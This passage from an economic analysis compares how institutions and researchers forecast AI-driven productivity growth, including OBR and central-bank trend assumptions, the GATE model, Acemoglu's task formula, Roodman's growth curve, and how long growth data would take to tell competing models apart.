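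Institutions have used such models mainly to study policy. The European Commission uses a version of its QUEST model with a research sector to simulate the effects of reforms. The Bank of England staff paper *Innovation, financial frictions, and persistent effects of monetary policy* (2026) studies how interest rates affect productivity through the financing of innovation.

AI could enter these models in two places, with very different effects. If AI doubled the adoption rate in the example from 5% to 10%, the backlog would shrink from 10 technologies to 5. Productivity would rise by 5% in total, half of it in less than two years, and growth would then return to its old rate. If AI instead raised discoveries from 0.5 to 0.6 a quarter, growth would eventually be a fifth higher, for as long as the faster pace of discovery lasted. A few years of good productivity figures would not be enough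 to tell which had happened.

But the model can't determine the size of either effect. Modellers also typically set research productivity so that long-run growth matches its historical average. Research and adoption then explain why growth departs from that average for a decade, but the average itself still comes from past data. The next section covers growth models built for advanced AI, which are meant to go further.

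### Repeated overestimates in Britain

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has published the forecasts behind the government's budgets since 2010, and its forecasts of productivity (output per hour worked) have mostly been too high. British productivity grew by about 2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis and much more slowly afterwards, but the OBR repeatedly expected growth to recover towards the earlier trend.

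*Trend setters* (2025), by the think tank Resolution Foundation, plots the OBR's successive productivity forecasts, which repeatedly rise more steeply than the actual figures. The OBR made its largest single downgrade, 0.6 percentage points, in November 2017. In October 2025 it still assumed trend growth of around 1.25% a year, although productivity had grown by only 0.1% a year since the pandemic. The Resolution Foundation pointed out that most other forecasters, including the Bank of England, assumed slower growth.

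The OBR lowered the trend again in November 2025. According to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*, the new path started at 0.7% in 2026 and reached 1.0% only in 2030. That adds up to 4.3% over the five years, compared with 6.4% at a constant 1.25%. The forecast for GDP growth in 2026 fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), published on the same day, explains its approach and adds alternative scenarios to the central forecast.

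Slow revision is hard to avoid when the trend is an average of the past. A simple filter, which separates the trend from temporary fluctuations, updates the estimated trend $\tau$ each year by a fraction $K$ of the latest surprise:

$$\tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + K\,(g_t - \tau_{t-1}).$$

If growth drops permanently from 2% to 0.5% and $K$ is 0.05, the estimated trend is 1.7% after five years, 1.4% after ten and 1.2% after fifteen. The OBR doesn't follow this rule, but its forecasts came down about as gradually. A larger $K$ would have lowered the estimate sooner, but it would also have moved it more after every ordinary good or bad year. The same filter would respond just as slowly to a rise in growth from AI. If growth rose from 1% to 2%, the estimate would reflect less than a fifth of the increase after four years.

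The OBR's missed forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they overlap and most wrongly predicted that growth would recover after the same very large crisis. They show how long forecasters can treat a lasting change as temporary, but not that official forecasters generally overestimate productivity.

The errors also look smaller now that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has changed how it measures hours worked. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) explains that the old labour survey had overstated hours, partly because people on holiday were less likely to answer it. Under the new method, output per hour grew by close to 1% a year over 2009–24, compared with an earlier estimate of around 0.5%. A forecast of 2% a year for that period would therefore have been about 1 percentage point too high instead of about 1.5.

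This revision came less than a year after the OBR's downgrade, which relied on the older figures. The OBR's new rate for 2030 matches the revised average, so the revision doesn't by itself justify reversing the downgrade. The change in method lowered the estimate of past hours worked but left past GDP unchanged, so a forecaster who now raises the productivity trend may have to lower the trend in hours.

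### AI at the Bank of England

The Bank of England chooses its long-run productivity trend separately from its forecasts of demand. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February assumes 1% a year, a figure the Bank introduced in 2019 after a decade of disappointing results. Filter models inform it, and judgement does the rest. Over the three years of the forecast, staff divide the growth of potential productivity, which excludes the effects of booms and slumps, into two parts:

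$$\text{growth in output per hour} = \tfrac{1}{3}\times\text{growth in capital per hour} + \text{TFP growth}.$$

Because TFP is a residual, it includes the effects of new technology, better management, trade barriers and measurement errors. If statisticians revise growth in hours down by half a percentage point a year and leave output and capital unchanged, TFP growth rises by a third of a point, even without any new technology.

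In February this calculation mostly left out AI. Companies had told the Bank they planned to meet higher demand by investing in automation and AI instead of hiring, and these plans supported its forecast for capital. Beyond that, the report treated AI as an upside risk to its central projection for growth. In a survey, firms expected AI to raise their productivity by about 0.6% a year over the next three years, but staff did not add this to the 1%.

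The Bank quantifies the effect of Brexit. Its central projection assumes that leaving the European Union will make potential productivity 3¼% lower by the end of 2028 than it would otherwise have been. The Bank could also adjust the trend by a stated amount for AI, but by November it had not done so.

By then British productivity had picked up, with output per worker growing by around 1.5% a year. Firms estimated that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over the past three years, which the Bank of England converts to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. Much of the rest appeared to be cyclical, because employers had kept more staff than they needed in 2022–23 and were now producing more without hiring. Productivity had also improved in retail and hospitality, where AI matters less, while productivity growth in information and communication was no higher than its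 pre-pandemic average.

AI affected the November forecast through demand. Staff attributed just under a fifth of GDP growth since the start of 2026 to new AI-related activity, such as programming, consulting and data services. They also expected demand for AI hardware to push up import prices. These effects come from building and installing AI, so they would fade if the investment stopped, whereas productivity gains from using AI could last.

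In the Bank's central projection, productivity growth still falls back to 1%, though the Bank now describes the upside risks from AI as increasing. Firms had raised their estimate of AI's contribution to productivity growth to 0.9 percentage points a year for the next three years. If they are right, AI will raise productivity by about 2.7% over that period, more than five times the gain they reported for the previous three years. They expect roughly half of this to come from slower employment growth, so output would be about 1.4% higher after three years.

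There is a reasonable case for leaving such a forecast out, because managers have no track record of predicting the effects of AI and a firm's gains may partly come at the expense of its competitors. But keeping the trend at 1% is also a forecast about AI. It implies that AI will add no more to growth than earlier technologies added on average in the past, or that something else will offset any extra contribution.

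### The ECB's adoption scenarios

ECB staff have gone further and calculated AI's effect from assumptions about exposure, productivity and adoption. *AI and the euro area economy*, a speech by Executive Board member Lane (2026), gives the main ones. Tasks that AI could affect account for 40% to 50% of GDP, and in some scenarios this share rises by ten percentage points over the decade. AI raises productivity in those tasks by 40%, an average from recent studies. Adoption is either slow, reaching 40% of employees after ten years as with earlier technologies, or fast, extrapolated from the pace of ChatGPT's first three years.

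TFP growth is 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year higher over the decade with fast AI adoption, and about 0.2 points higher with slow adoption. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić gave the same range for fast adoption, and roughly half as much for slower adoption, in a speech on 4 December 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*).

Multiplying the slow case's assumptions (40% of GDP, 40% adoption and a 40% gain) gives 6.4% over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year, which is three times the staff estimate. The full calculation must therefore reduce the gains further, perhaps because people who use AI don't use it for every task it could help with. A reduction of that size affects the result as much as the speed of adoption does.

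Adoption is also hard to define. In the slow scenario, 40% of employees use AI after ten years, but in the ECB's own survey the share of workers using it had already risen from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Stanciuc reports that it was more than half by December 2026. If any use counts as adoption, the slow scenario was out of date before Lane presented it. However, only 7% of euro-area firms said they used AI significantly, and he notes that earlier technologies raised productivity mainly when firms reorganised around them. If adoption means that kind of change, it could still be slow.

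The ECB's estimate thus comes from a small structural model that is separate from the bank's main forecasting model. Neither speech presents the estimate as part of the ECB's official projections. To include it, forecasters would have to add it to the productivity trend, just as they add judgement to other equations. It would then enter the main model as an adjustment, even though it came from a structural model.

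The calculation also counts only savings on existing tasks. Like a higher adoption rate in Comin and Gertler's model, these savings raise the level of productivity and then stop adding to growth. Lane acknowledges that studies in which AI also speeds up innovation find larger gains, and that hard-to-automate tasks could limit the total. The estimates he lists range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.66% in total over ten years to 3.4 percentage points a year in a McKinsey study that also counts other automation. The difference between the ECB's fast and slow scenarios is small compared with that range, so the two scenarios reflect only uncertainty about adoption, not about AI as a whole.

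### The CBO and current US data

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for Congress, forecasts ten years ahead and further, so it depends on the trend more than a central bank does. It projects the economy's capacity with a growth model, which Robert Shackleton described in a 2018 working paper. In this model, labour, capital and TFP determine output, and analysts project TFP largely from its past trend.

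AI can enter this kind of model only as a change to assumed TFP growth. An extra 0.1 points a year, for example, would raise TFP by about 1% after ten years. In the model, higher output then leads to more saving and investment. If capital receives a third of income, the eventual effect on output is about one and a half times the effect on TFP. Analysts have to get the 0.1 from outside the model, because the model doesn't include automation or research.

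The latest US data don't yet help much in choosing the number. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the late 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Growth was slower in the 2010s, but the total doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of the business cycle, general investment or changes in the mix of jobs.

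Suppose AI adds 0.4 points to annual growth from now on, the top of the ECB's range, and everything else makes growth vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 points a year. Even if forecasters knew the old trend exactly, they would need 36 years of data before the extra growth was twice its standard error. An extra 3 points would pass that threshold in the first year. Aggregate productivity figures can therefore show a very large effect quickly, and current productivity growth of 2.1% makes it unlikely that one has already begun. The figures are little help in telling an effect of 0.1 points from one of 0.4, particularly when a new way of counting hours can change estimates of British productivity growth by half a point a year over fifteen years.

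## How do forecasts of AI-driven growth already combine trends and mechanisms?

Most forecasts of AI-driven growth draw on both past trends and a theory of how AI raises output, but they use the trend at different stages. Ege Erdil and his co-authors at the research organisation Epoch AI start from trends in computing and use mechanisms to turn them into growth forecasts. Daron Acemoglu calculates AI's contribution from a mechanism alone, as do Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, so a forecaster then has to add the result to a trend. Unlike Erdil, David Roodman started with growth theory, which gave him the shape of a curve that he then fitted to thousands of years of world output.

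### GATE: from computing power to growth

*GATE* (Erdil et al., 2025) models the world economy in three parts. The first tracks the computing power available for AI, the second converts that power into the share of work tasks AI can do, and the third calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

The key quantity is effective compute: the number of operations AI hardware can perform, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms halve the operations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles. Software efficiency $S$ starts at 1 in 2025 and grows at the rate

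$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\,S^{-0.32}\,I^{\,0.14}\left(1-\frac{\ln S}{\ln S_{\max}}\right),$$

where $I$ is annual spending on software research. Progress gets harder as $S$ rises, extra spending has diminishing returns, and growth slows further as $S$ approaches a ceiling, $S_{\max}$, of 10,000. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form.

GATE uses the past trend mainly to set initial growth rates, through $\theta$. Erdil and his co-authors set $\theta$ so that software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year and hardware efficiency by 27.5%, in line with estimates of recent progress. After that, the mechanism determines growth, and it slows software progress sharply. With the default values, once software is ten times as efficient as in 2025, the same research spending yields growth of only 25% a year. Getting back to 70% would take about 1,500 times as much spending.

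The automation rule ranks all work tasks from easiest to hardest for AI. Let $C$ be the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because a model can do harder tasks if it computes for longer when it is used. With the defaults, the share of tasks AI can do is roughly

$$f = 0.10 + 0.15\,(\log_{10} C - 30.5)$$

for values of $C$ between $10^{30.5}$ and $10^{36.5}$. Below that range the share stays at 10%, and above it AI can do everything. Each tenfold increase in $C$ within the range thus automates another 15% of tasks. At the start of 2025, $C$ was about $10^{28.2}$, so it had to rise some 200-fold before automation increased at all.

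In the growth model, digital workers join human ones in the automated tasks, and the tasks that only people can do limit how much this raises output. With unlimited AI labour in the automated tasks, a fixed capital stock and the default settings, output could be at most about three times its level without automation if AI did half of all tasks, and about 45 times if it did 90%. These limits assume that displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks. If they couldn't move, the limits would be two and ten times. Most of the potential for very fast growth therefore depends on the last tasks to be automated, which are also the furthest from anything forecasters have observed.

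Finally, a single planner with perfect foresight divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware and research. More output pays for more computing power, which automates more tasks and raises output again. Expanding hardware quickly is expensive in the model, because chip factories and their suppliers take years to build.

### What the data determine in GATE

The inputs differ greatly in how much evidence they have behind them:

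| Input | Default | Range offered to users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial growth in software efficiency | 70% a year | not set directly | Estimates of recent progress |
| Initial growth in hardware efficiency | 27.5% a year | not set directly | Estimates of recent progress |
| Effect of capital on output (elasticity) | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Estimates of capital's share of income |
| Ease of replacing one task with another ($\rho$) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Estimates for the economy as a whole |
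| Effective compute for full automation | $10^{36.5}$ | $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ | Comparisons with the brain and evolution |
| Point at which automation picks up (0 = only at the end, 1 = at once) | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Judgement from weak evidence |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10,000 | 50 to 100 million | Rough arguments, "highly speculative" |
| Steepness of the cost of expanding hardware | 4 | 3 to 5 | Assumed to exceed that of ordinary capital |

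The better-supported inputs describe the economy and the recent pace of computing. The inputs that connect computing to work are mostly assumptions, and no standard growth model contains them. The range for the compute needed for full automation spans eight orders of magnitude. According to *GATE*, computing power has recently been growing by about five orders of magnitude a decade, so at that pace it would take 16 years to get from the bottom of the range to the top.

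Even some of GATE's estimated parameters are based on evidence about something else. The parameter $\rho$ represents how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, but its value is based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. The estimate of the returns to software research rests partly on the history of a single chess program, Stockfish, because it had by far the best data.

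GATE also leaves out the ordinary trend in productivity. It holds TFP constant, so if AI stopped improving, output per worker would eventually stop growing too. A central bank combining GATE with its own forecast would have to add the other sources of growth back in. Erdil and his co-authors acknowledge that leaving out these sources, and any effect of AI on research outside computing, could make the forecasts too low. The perfectly informed planner has the opposite effect. It counts all the benefits of research, including those a private company couldn't sell, so it may invest far more than real firms would. An optional setting reduces this investment, by default to what the planner would choose if it thought research spending were an eighth as effective.

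### One formula and a tenfold difference

Acemoglu's forecast is much simpler. If AI reduces the cost of tasks that account for 1% of GDP by a tenth, the economy can produce the same output with about 0.1% fewer resources, which is a TFP gain of 0.1%. His formula applies this to every affected task:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{exposed share} \times \text{profitable share} \times \text{cost saving} \times \text{labour share}.$$

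The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, and the profitable share is the part of those tasks that firms would find worth automating within ten years. The last term is there because the savings apply to labour costs. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in the same year, 2024, and MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs beside Acemoglu's:

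| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The difference comes from several inputs. Each of Aghion and Bunel's assumptions is at most three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them. Replacing Acemoglu's exposed share with theirs raises his result from 0.66% to 2.0%. Also using their profitable share raises it to 4.3%, and using their cost saving as well raises it to 6.4%.

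Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors used similar inputs in 2026 and published three scenarios instead of one forecast. TFP rises over six years by 0.7% in the modest scenario, 3.1% in the substantial one and 13.4% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, and people use it in 60% of the cases where they could. The annual gains range from 0.12 to 2.1 percentage points, so the inputs matter even more here than they did when Acemoglu disagreed with Aghion and Bunel.

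Economists who agree on this mechanism can therefore still disagree by a factor of ten or more. The formula shows where they disagree, and surveys and experiments can measure some of its inputs. But like the ECB's calculation, it counts only one-off savings on existing tasks. It doesn't model how AI's capabilities change over time, so a forecaster who expects them to keep improving has to choose higher inputs. Falling computing costs, for example, would make more tasks profitable to automate.

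Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by analogy with electricity in the 1920s and computers around the turn of the century. This gave an increase in productivity growth of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, compared with 0.68 from the formula. They presented both estimates but didn't combine them.

### Growth curves from history

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) contains no AI at all. It fits a single equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random shocks and some details, the equation is

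$$\frac{\dot Y}{Y} = a\,Y^{B},$$

where $Y$ is world output. If $B$ is zero, output grows at a constant rate. If $B$ is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The theoretical reason to expect this is that a larger economy can support more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further. The data then determine $B$, so the theory supplies the form of the curve and history supplies the numbers.

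If $B$ is positive and output is currently growing at rate $g$, output would reach infinity in $1/(Bg)$ years. At 3% growth, that is 67 years if $B$ is 0.5 and 333 years if $B$ is 0.1. Roodman's median estimate for the date was 2047. He treated this as a sign that the equation leaves something out, such as limited natural resources, rather than as a literal forecast. He also showed that a model in which production uses up resources could end in collapse instead.

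The main objection is that the curve has fitted the data poorly for half a century. World output has multiplied several times since the 1960s, but its growth rate has fallen. One explanation is that richer families have fewer children, so higher output no longer produces more people to have ideas. Advanced AI might restore this link, because an economy could spend its extra output on digital researchers. But that argument depends on a mechanism, and twelve thousand years of output data cannot show whether AI will work that way.

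GATE leaves this mechanism out for practical reasons. Letting AI speed up productivity growth in general would, for many parameter values, produce the same kind of accelerating growth, which is hard to include in the planner's calculations. The two models therefore give different long-run growth forecasts partly because GATE excludes this feedback. Models like GATE often predict that growth levels off after full automation.

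Forecasters can also use history to set the size of a mechanism's effect. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a model of the economy and the climate. In their model, AI speeds up TFP growth and raises capital's share of income. Because published estimates of AI's effects vary widely, they ran the model for two historical comparisons. If AI resembles earlier information technology, output per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. If it resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1% by 2100. Without AI, growth in DICE declines to 1.8%. Ye and colleagues treat the two cases as lower and upper bounds and calculate climate policy separately for each.

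### A shortage of customers

The mechanisms described so far limit growth through production, because some tasks still need people. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, proposed a limit that comes from demand. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment and lower the share that consumers buy. This could deprive AI developers of the returns that pay for further innovation.

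For example, if consumption falls from 75% to 50% of output, the economy has to grow by 50% to keep the consumer market the same size. If output grows by less than that, the consumer market shrinks while the economy expands. AI developers could partly avoid the problem by selling to other firms, such as those building data centres, so the size of the effect depends on how much of their income ultimately comes from consumers.

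GATE can't represent this, because its planner invests whenever that raises people's consumption over time and never has to find customers. Two structural forecasts could therefore have AI automating tasks at the same pace and still differ widely on growth, and no trend in computing power could show which was right.

### The trends are uncertain too

Forecasters who distrust such mechanisms may prefer to extend trends in AI, but some of the measurements behind those trends are estimates. Companies often don't publish how much computing power they use to train a model. For the largest training run at the start of 2025, that of Google's Gemini Ultra, GATE uses a figure of $5\times10^{25}$ operations. This figure combines an inference from the model's test results with details of the hardware.

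In December 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of its models' training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. In a LessWrong discussion of the figures, under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another user pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. This matters for GATE because it depends on the largest training run.

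If a model achieved the same results with less computing power than outsiders thought, its algorithms must have been better than they thought. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. This correction may barely change the estimate of effective compute, but it can change the forecast, because growth in hardware depends on money, factories and electricity, while better software immediately improves every chip already in use. GATE assumes that software progress slows sharply as $S$ rises, so attributing more of the past gains to software makes that assumption more important.

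Progress in AI capabilities has also changed speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before, with the change in April 2024. A straight line through all four years would rise about a quarter more slowly than the latest trend. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

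These results also depend on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike a thermometer. A ten-point gain at the top of an index may not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain at the bottom, so an apparent acceleration could partly come from the way the index is built. Pretraining loss, which Kaplan discusses, is a consistent measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But it doesn't include the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error, so it would leave out much of the progress from reasoning models.

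Economic forecasts have an advantage here because a percentage point of output growth has a clear meaning. But forecasters still have to estimate how capability translates into output, which is harder when capability is measured on an uneven scale.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

The trend in AI could also steepen if AI does more of the research that improves it. Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the lab had found no significant speed-up in the lab's progress from using AI. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

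The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next ones. He said this in an interview and gave no measurement to compare with October's.

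The two statements can both be true. If improvements get harder to find, research effort has to grow to keep progress steady. With GATE's default values, every doubling of software efficiency requires nearly five times as much research spending to maintain the same growth rate, even without a ceiling. AI could supply much of that extra effort, making it a major factor in progress, while the index stayed on its old trend. But larger budgets for people and computing power could produce the same trend, so we can't tell from the index how much AI contributed.

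Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish the share of their AI research that AI performs. That would be more direct evidence, but a high share wouldn't establish a large speed-up. If AI did 90% of the work and people remained the bottleneck for the rest, progress might be only moderately faster, just as unautomated tasks limit output in GATE.

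GATE includes this feedback only indirectly. In the model, AI raises output, which pays for more research on chips and software, but digital workers don't explicitly replace researchers. A forecaster who accepted Kavukcuoglu's account would have to use judgement to raise the model's returns to research spending.

### Weights and track records

None of these forecasts explicitly weights trend against mechanism, as λ does in a DSGE-VAR. GATE comes closest when users switch on its uncertainty setting, which has the planner assign probabilities to several automation paths, including some that stop before AI can do every task. But the probabilities affect only how much the planner invests. The path that occurs always ends in full automation, so the setting does not give a probability that growth will follow its old trend. In Roodman's equation, the data can pull $B$ towards zero, which would mean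 constant growth, but he didn't set a separate weight for the theory.

No one has scored these growth forecasts against the outcomes they predicted, either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found a similar problem in forecasts of when AI will match people at most valuable work. Those forecasters have too few resolved predictions to check how reliable their probabilities are, and independent researchers have not adequately validated the influential models. Epoch AI's comparison of curves tested predictions on unseen data, but only for AI capabilities, not economic output.

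The growth forecasts will take years to resolve, and even then aggregate data may not distinguish between them. With the standard deviation of 1.2 points a year from the earlier US example, the results from Acemoglu and from Aghion and Bunel would be only 1.6 standard errors apart after a decade. Korinek and his co-authors' extreme scenario is easier to check, because under the same assumptions it would be about four standard errors above their modest one after six years. Forecasters could learn more, and sooner, by scoring forecasts of each input separately, such as the share of tasks that firms automate and the costs they save.

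## Which lessons from macroeconomic forecasting carry over to AI-driven growth?

Authors who have compared AI forecasts with macroeconomic ones disagree about how similar the two are. Sarma and colleagues describe macroeconomic modelling as a mature field, in which competing groups have refined their models for decades. They consider forecasts of advanced AI closer to early climate projections or pandemic planning, because the events that could test them are too rare. Kishor (2026), in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, examines three decades of ten-year macroeconomic productivity forecasts as a guide to AI. Neither work discusses how much weight to give structural and statistical models, so the conclusions about weights below are inferences from the macroeconomic evidence, except where a named author draws them.

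### Five conditions

The table compares the two fields on five conditions that determine whether model weights learned in one are useful in the other. The entries are judgements, not published ratings.

| Condition | Macroeconomic forecasts | Forecasts of AI-driven growth |
|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | Decades of quarterly forecasts, but few separate ten-year periods | None |
| Horizon | Usually up to three years | Ten years or more |
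| Can past data tell the models apart? | Partly, and hardly at all in calm periods | Hardly at all |
| Long-run growth trend | Usually assumed | Partly explained |
| Has the decisive mechanism operated before? | Usually | For automating tasks, yes; for AI doing most research, no |

Macroeconomics has a large record of past forecasts, but they are mostly short-term. *Learning from forecast errors* uses a dataset of about two million entries, but these cover many variables, models and horizons for the same quarters, and the Bank of England mainly evaluates forecasts made since 2015. Even macroeconomics has little evidence on ten-year forecasts. The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected ten-year productivity forecasts since the early 1990s, which is only long enough for three ten-year periods that don't overlap.

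Some AI forecasters deliberately look no more than a decade ahead. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of long-range predictions about AI, notes that Acemoglu limited his forecast to ten years and was sceptical of longer forecasts of AI's effect on research. That limit makes his forecast easier to check, but it leaves out the period in which faster research would have most of its effect.

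Past data don't help much either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) concludes that AI's overall economic effect is still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. Macroeconomists have a milder version of this problem. Edge and Gürkaynak argued that a model that can't forecast in a calm period may still give reasonable estimates of what a different policy would do. The same could be true of a model of AI and growth. But economists can check a monetary model's estimates against past policy changes, and they can't check a model of AI and growth this way because no past economy had AI systems doing research.

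The condition on the growth trend weakens the precedent most. The DSGE models and VARs that economists have pooled differ mainly in how they describe the economy's return to its trend, so the weights reflect how well each model describes fluctuations. Forecasters of AI-driven growth disagree about the trend itself. Giving a DSGE model a 30% weight when forecasting next quarter's output is therefore no reason to give an automation model the same weight when forecasting output in 2045.

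*Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) separates an economy's regular forces from the events that suddenly change them. One of its examples is a 1984 banking law that allowed interest on accounts from which people could withdraw at any time. The law abruptly changed the demand for money, but through a familiar influence, the return people give up by holding money instead of other assets. A forecaster who knew about the law in advance could have estimated its effect from past responses to that return. AI that saves labour on existing tasks is a similar case, because firms have been automating tasks for two centuries. But if AI did most of the research, forecasters would have no past responses to use.

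### How long would growth data take to decide?

Suppose one model has growth staying at 2% a year, while another has AI raising it to 3% from next year. The models are identical until then, so they fit all the data to date equally well. The Bayes factor, the ratio of the probability densities that the two models give to the data, is therefore 1. This leaves the prior odds unchanged, so the weights on the models are still the ones the forecaster chose by judgement.

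Let $\mu$ be growth in the trend model, $\delta$ the gap between the two growth rates, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the yearly noise. When growth in year $t$ turns out to be $g_t$, the log of the Bayes factor in favour of the AI model changes by

$$\frac{\delta\,[\,2(g_t-\mu)-\delta\,]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the AI model is right, $g_t-\mu$ is equal to $\delta$ on average, and the expected change is

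$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

a year. A $\sigma$ of 2 points is realistic for annual GDP growth. With a gap of 1 point, the log Bayes factor then rises by 0.125 a year. Evidence of 10 to 1 requires a total of 2.3, which takes about 18 years. With a gap of 3 points it rises by 1.125 a year and gets there in about 2 years.

Those are averages, and the actual evidence depends heavily on luck. When the gap is 1 point, a year of exactly 3% growth multiplies the odds on the AI model by 1.13, but one recession year of −1% cancels the gains from seven such years. When the expected evidence reaches 10 to 1, there is a one-in-seven chance that the actual data favour the trend model. A forecaster would need about 57 years for a 90% chance of getting evidence of 10 to 1 with the smaller gap, and a little over 6 years with the larger one.

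A gap of 1 percentage point is about what economists expect from very rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast growth if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median forecast was 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% when the question did not specify a scenario. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. A forecaster who gives the faster model a 14% probability, then sees evidence favouring it by 10 to 1, would raise that probability to only 62%.

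The wait is also longer if growth picks up gradually. If the gap widens by 0.2 percentage points a year, it reaches one point after five years, but the expected evidence by then is only about 1.3 to 1. The expected evidence passes 10 to 1 in the eleventh year, and most of it comes from the last few years.

Serial correlation, the tendency of good or bad years to follow each other, lengthens these periods further because each new year partly repeats the last. If a fraction $\rho$ of a year's deviation from the average carries over into the next, each further year adds only $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ times as much evidence as an independent year would. With $\rho$ at 0.3, the 18 years become about 33 and the 2 years about 3.

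Data revisions can do more harm than that, because a lasting bias doesn't average out over time as random measurement errors do. If statisticians understate growth by half a point every year, an economy growing at 3% appears to grow at 2.5%. That is halfway between the two models' predictions, so the data are expected to favor neither model, however long the forecaster waits. The revision to British hours worked showed that an error of this size is quite possible. Estimates for single years can be off by much more. Kishor recounts that the first estimate of US productivity growth in 1996 was 0.8%, and later revisions raised it to 2.7%.

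### Evidence that arrives earlier

Forecasters can shorten the wait by using a less noisy series. If productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, it takes less than 7 years to gather 10-to-1 evidence of a 1-point gap. They can also use several series at once. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) applies James Kahn and Robert Rich's statistical model, in which trend US productivity growth switches between 1.3% and 3.0%. The model also uses wages and consumption, which tend to follow productivity in the long run. Using only the data available at each date, it would have detected the speed-up of 1997 and the slowdown of 2005 within about two years.

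Kahn and Rich published the model in 2006 and 2007, so the test on the 1990s benefits from hindsight about which series to include. The model has also given false alarms, mostly around recessions. In August 2024 it indicated low trend growth. By November the probability of the high-growth state had risen to 41%, largely because of data revisions. These raised estimated productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.2 percentage points a year, and wage and consumption growth by more.

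The answer also depends on how productivity is measured. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a similar model and puts the probability of a high-growth state in late 2025 at 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on TFP. Investment in AI equipment directly raises output per hour, but not TFP. With data ending in 1997, the model gave similarly mixed signals, although the boom had already begun. These models also take their growth states from past data, so they can detect a return to the growth rates of the 1990s but have no state for growth of 10%.

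Faster growth doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that US industries that adopted more AI also had faster productivity growth, but that AI adoption explained little of the overall pickup since late 2022. Even the size of the pickup was uncertain at first. In early 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson put 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7%, according to Fortune (2026). The Economist's estimate, reported in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, was 1.9%.

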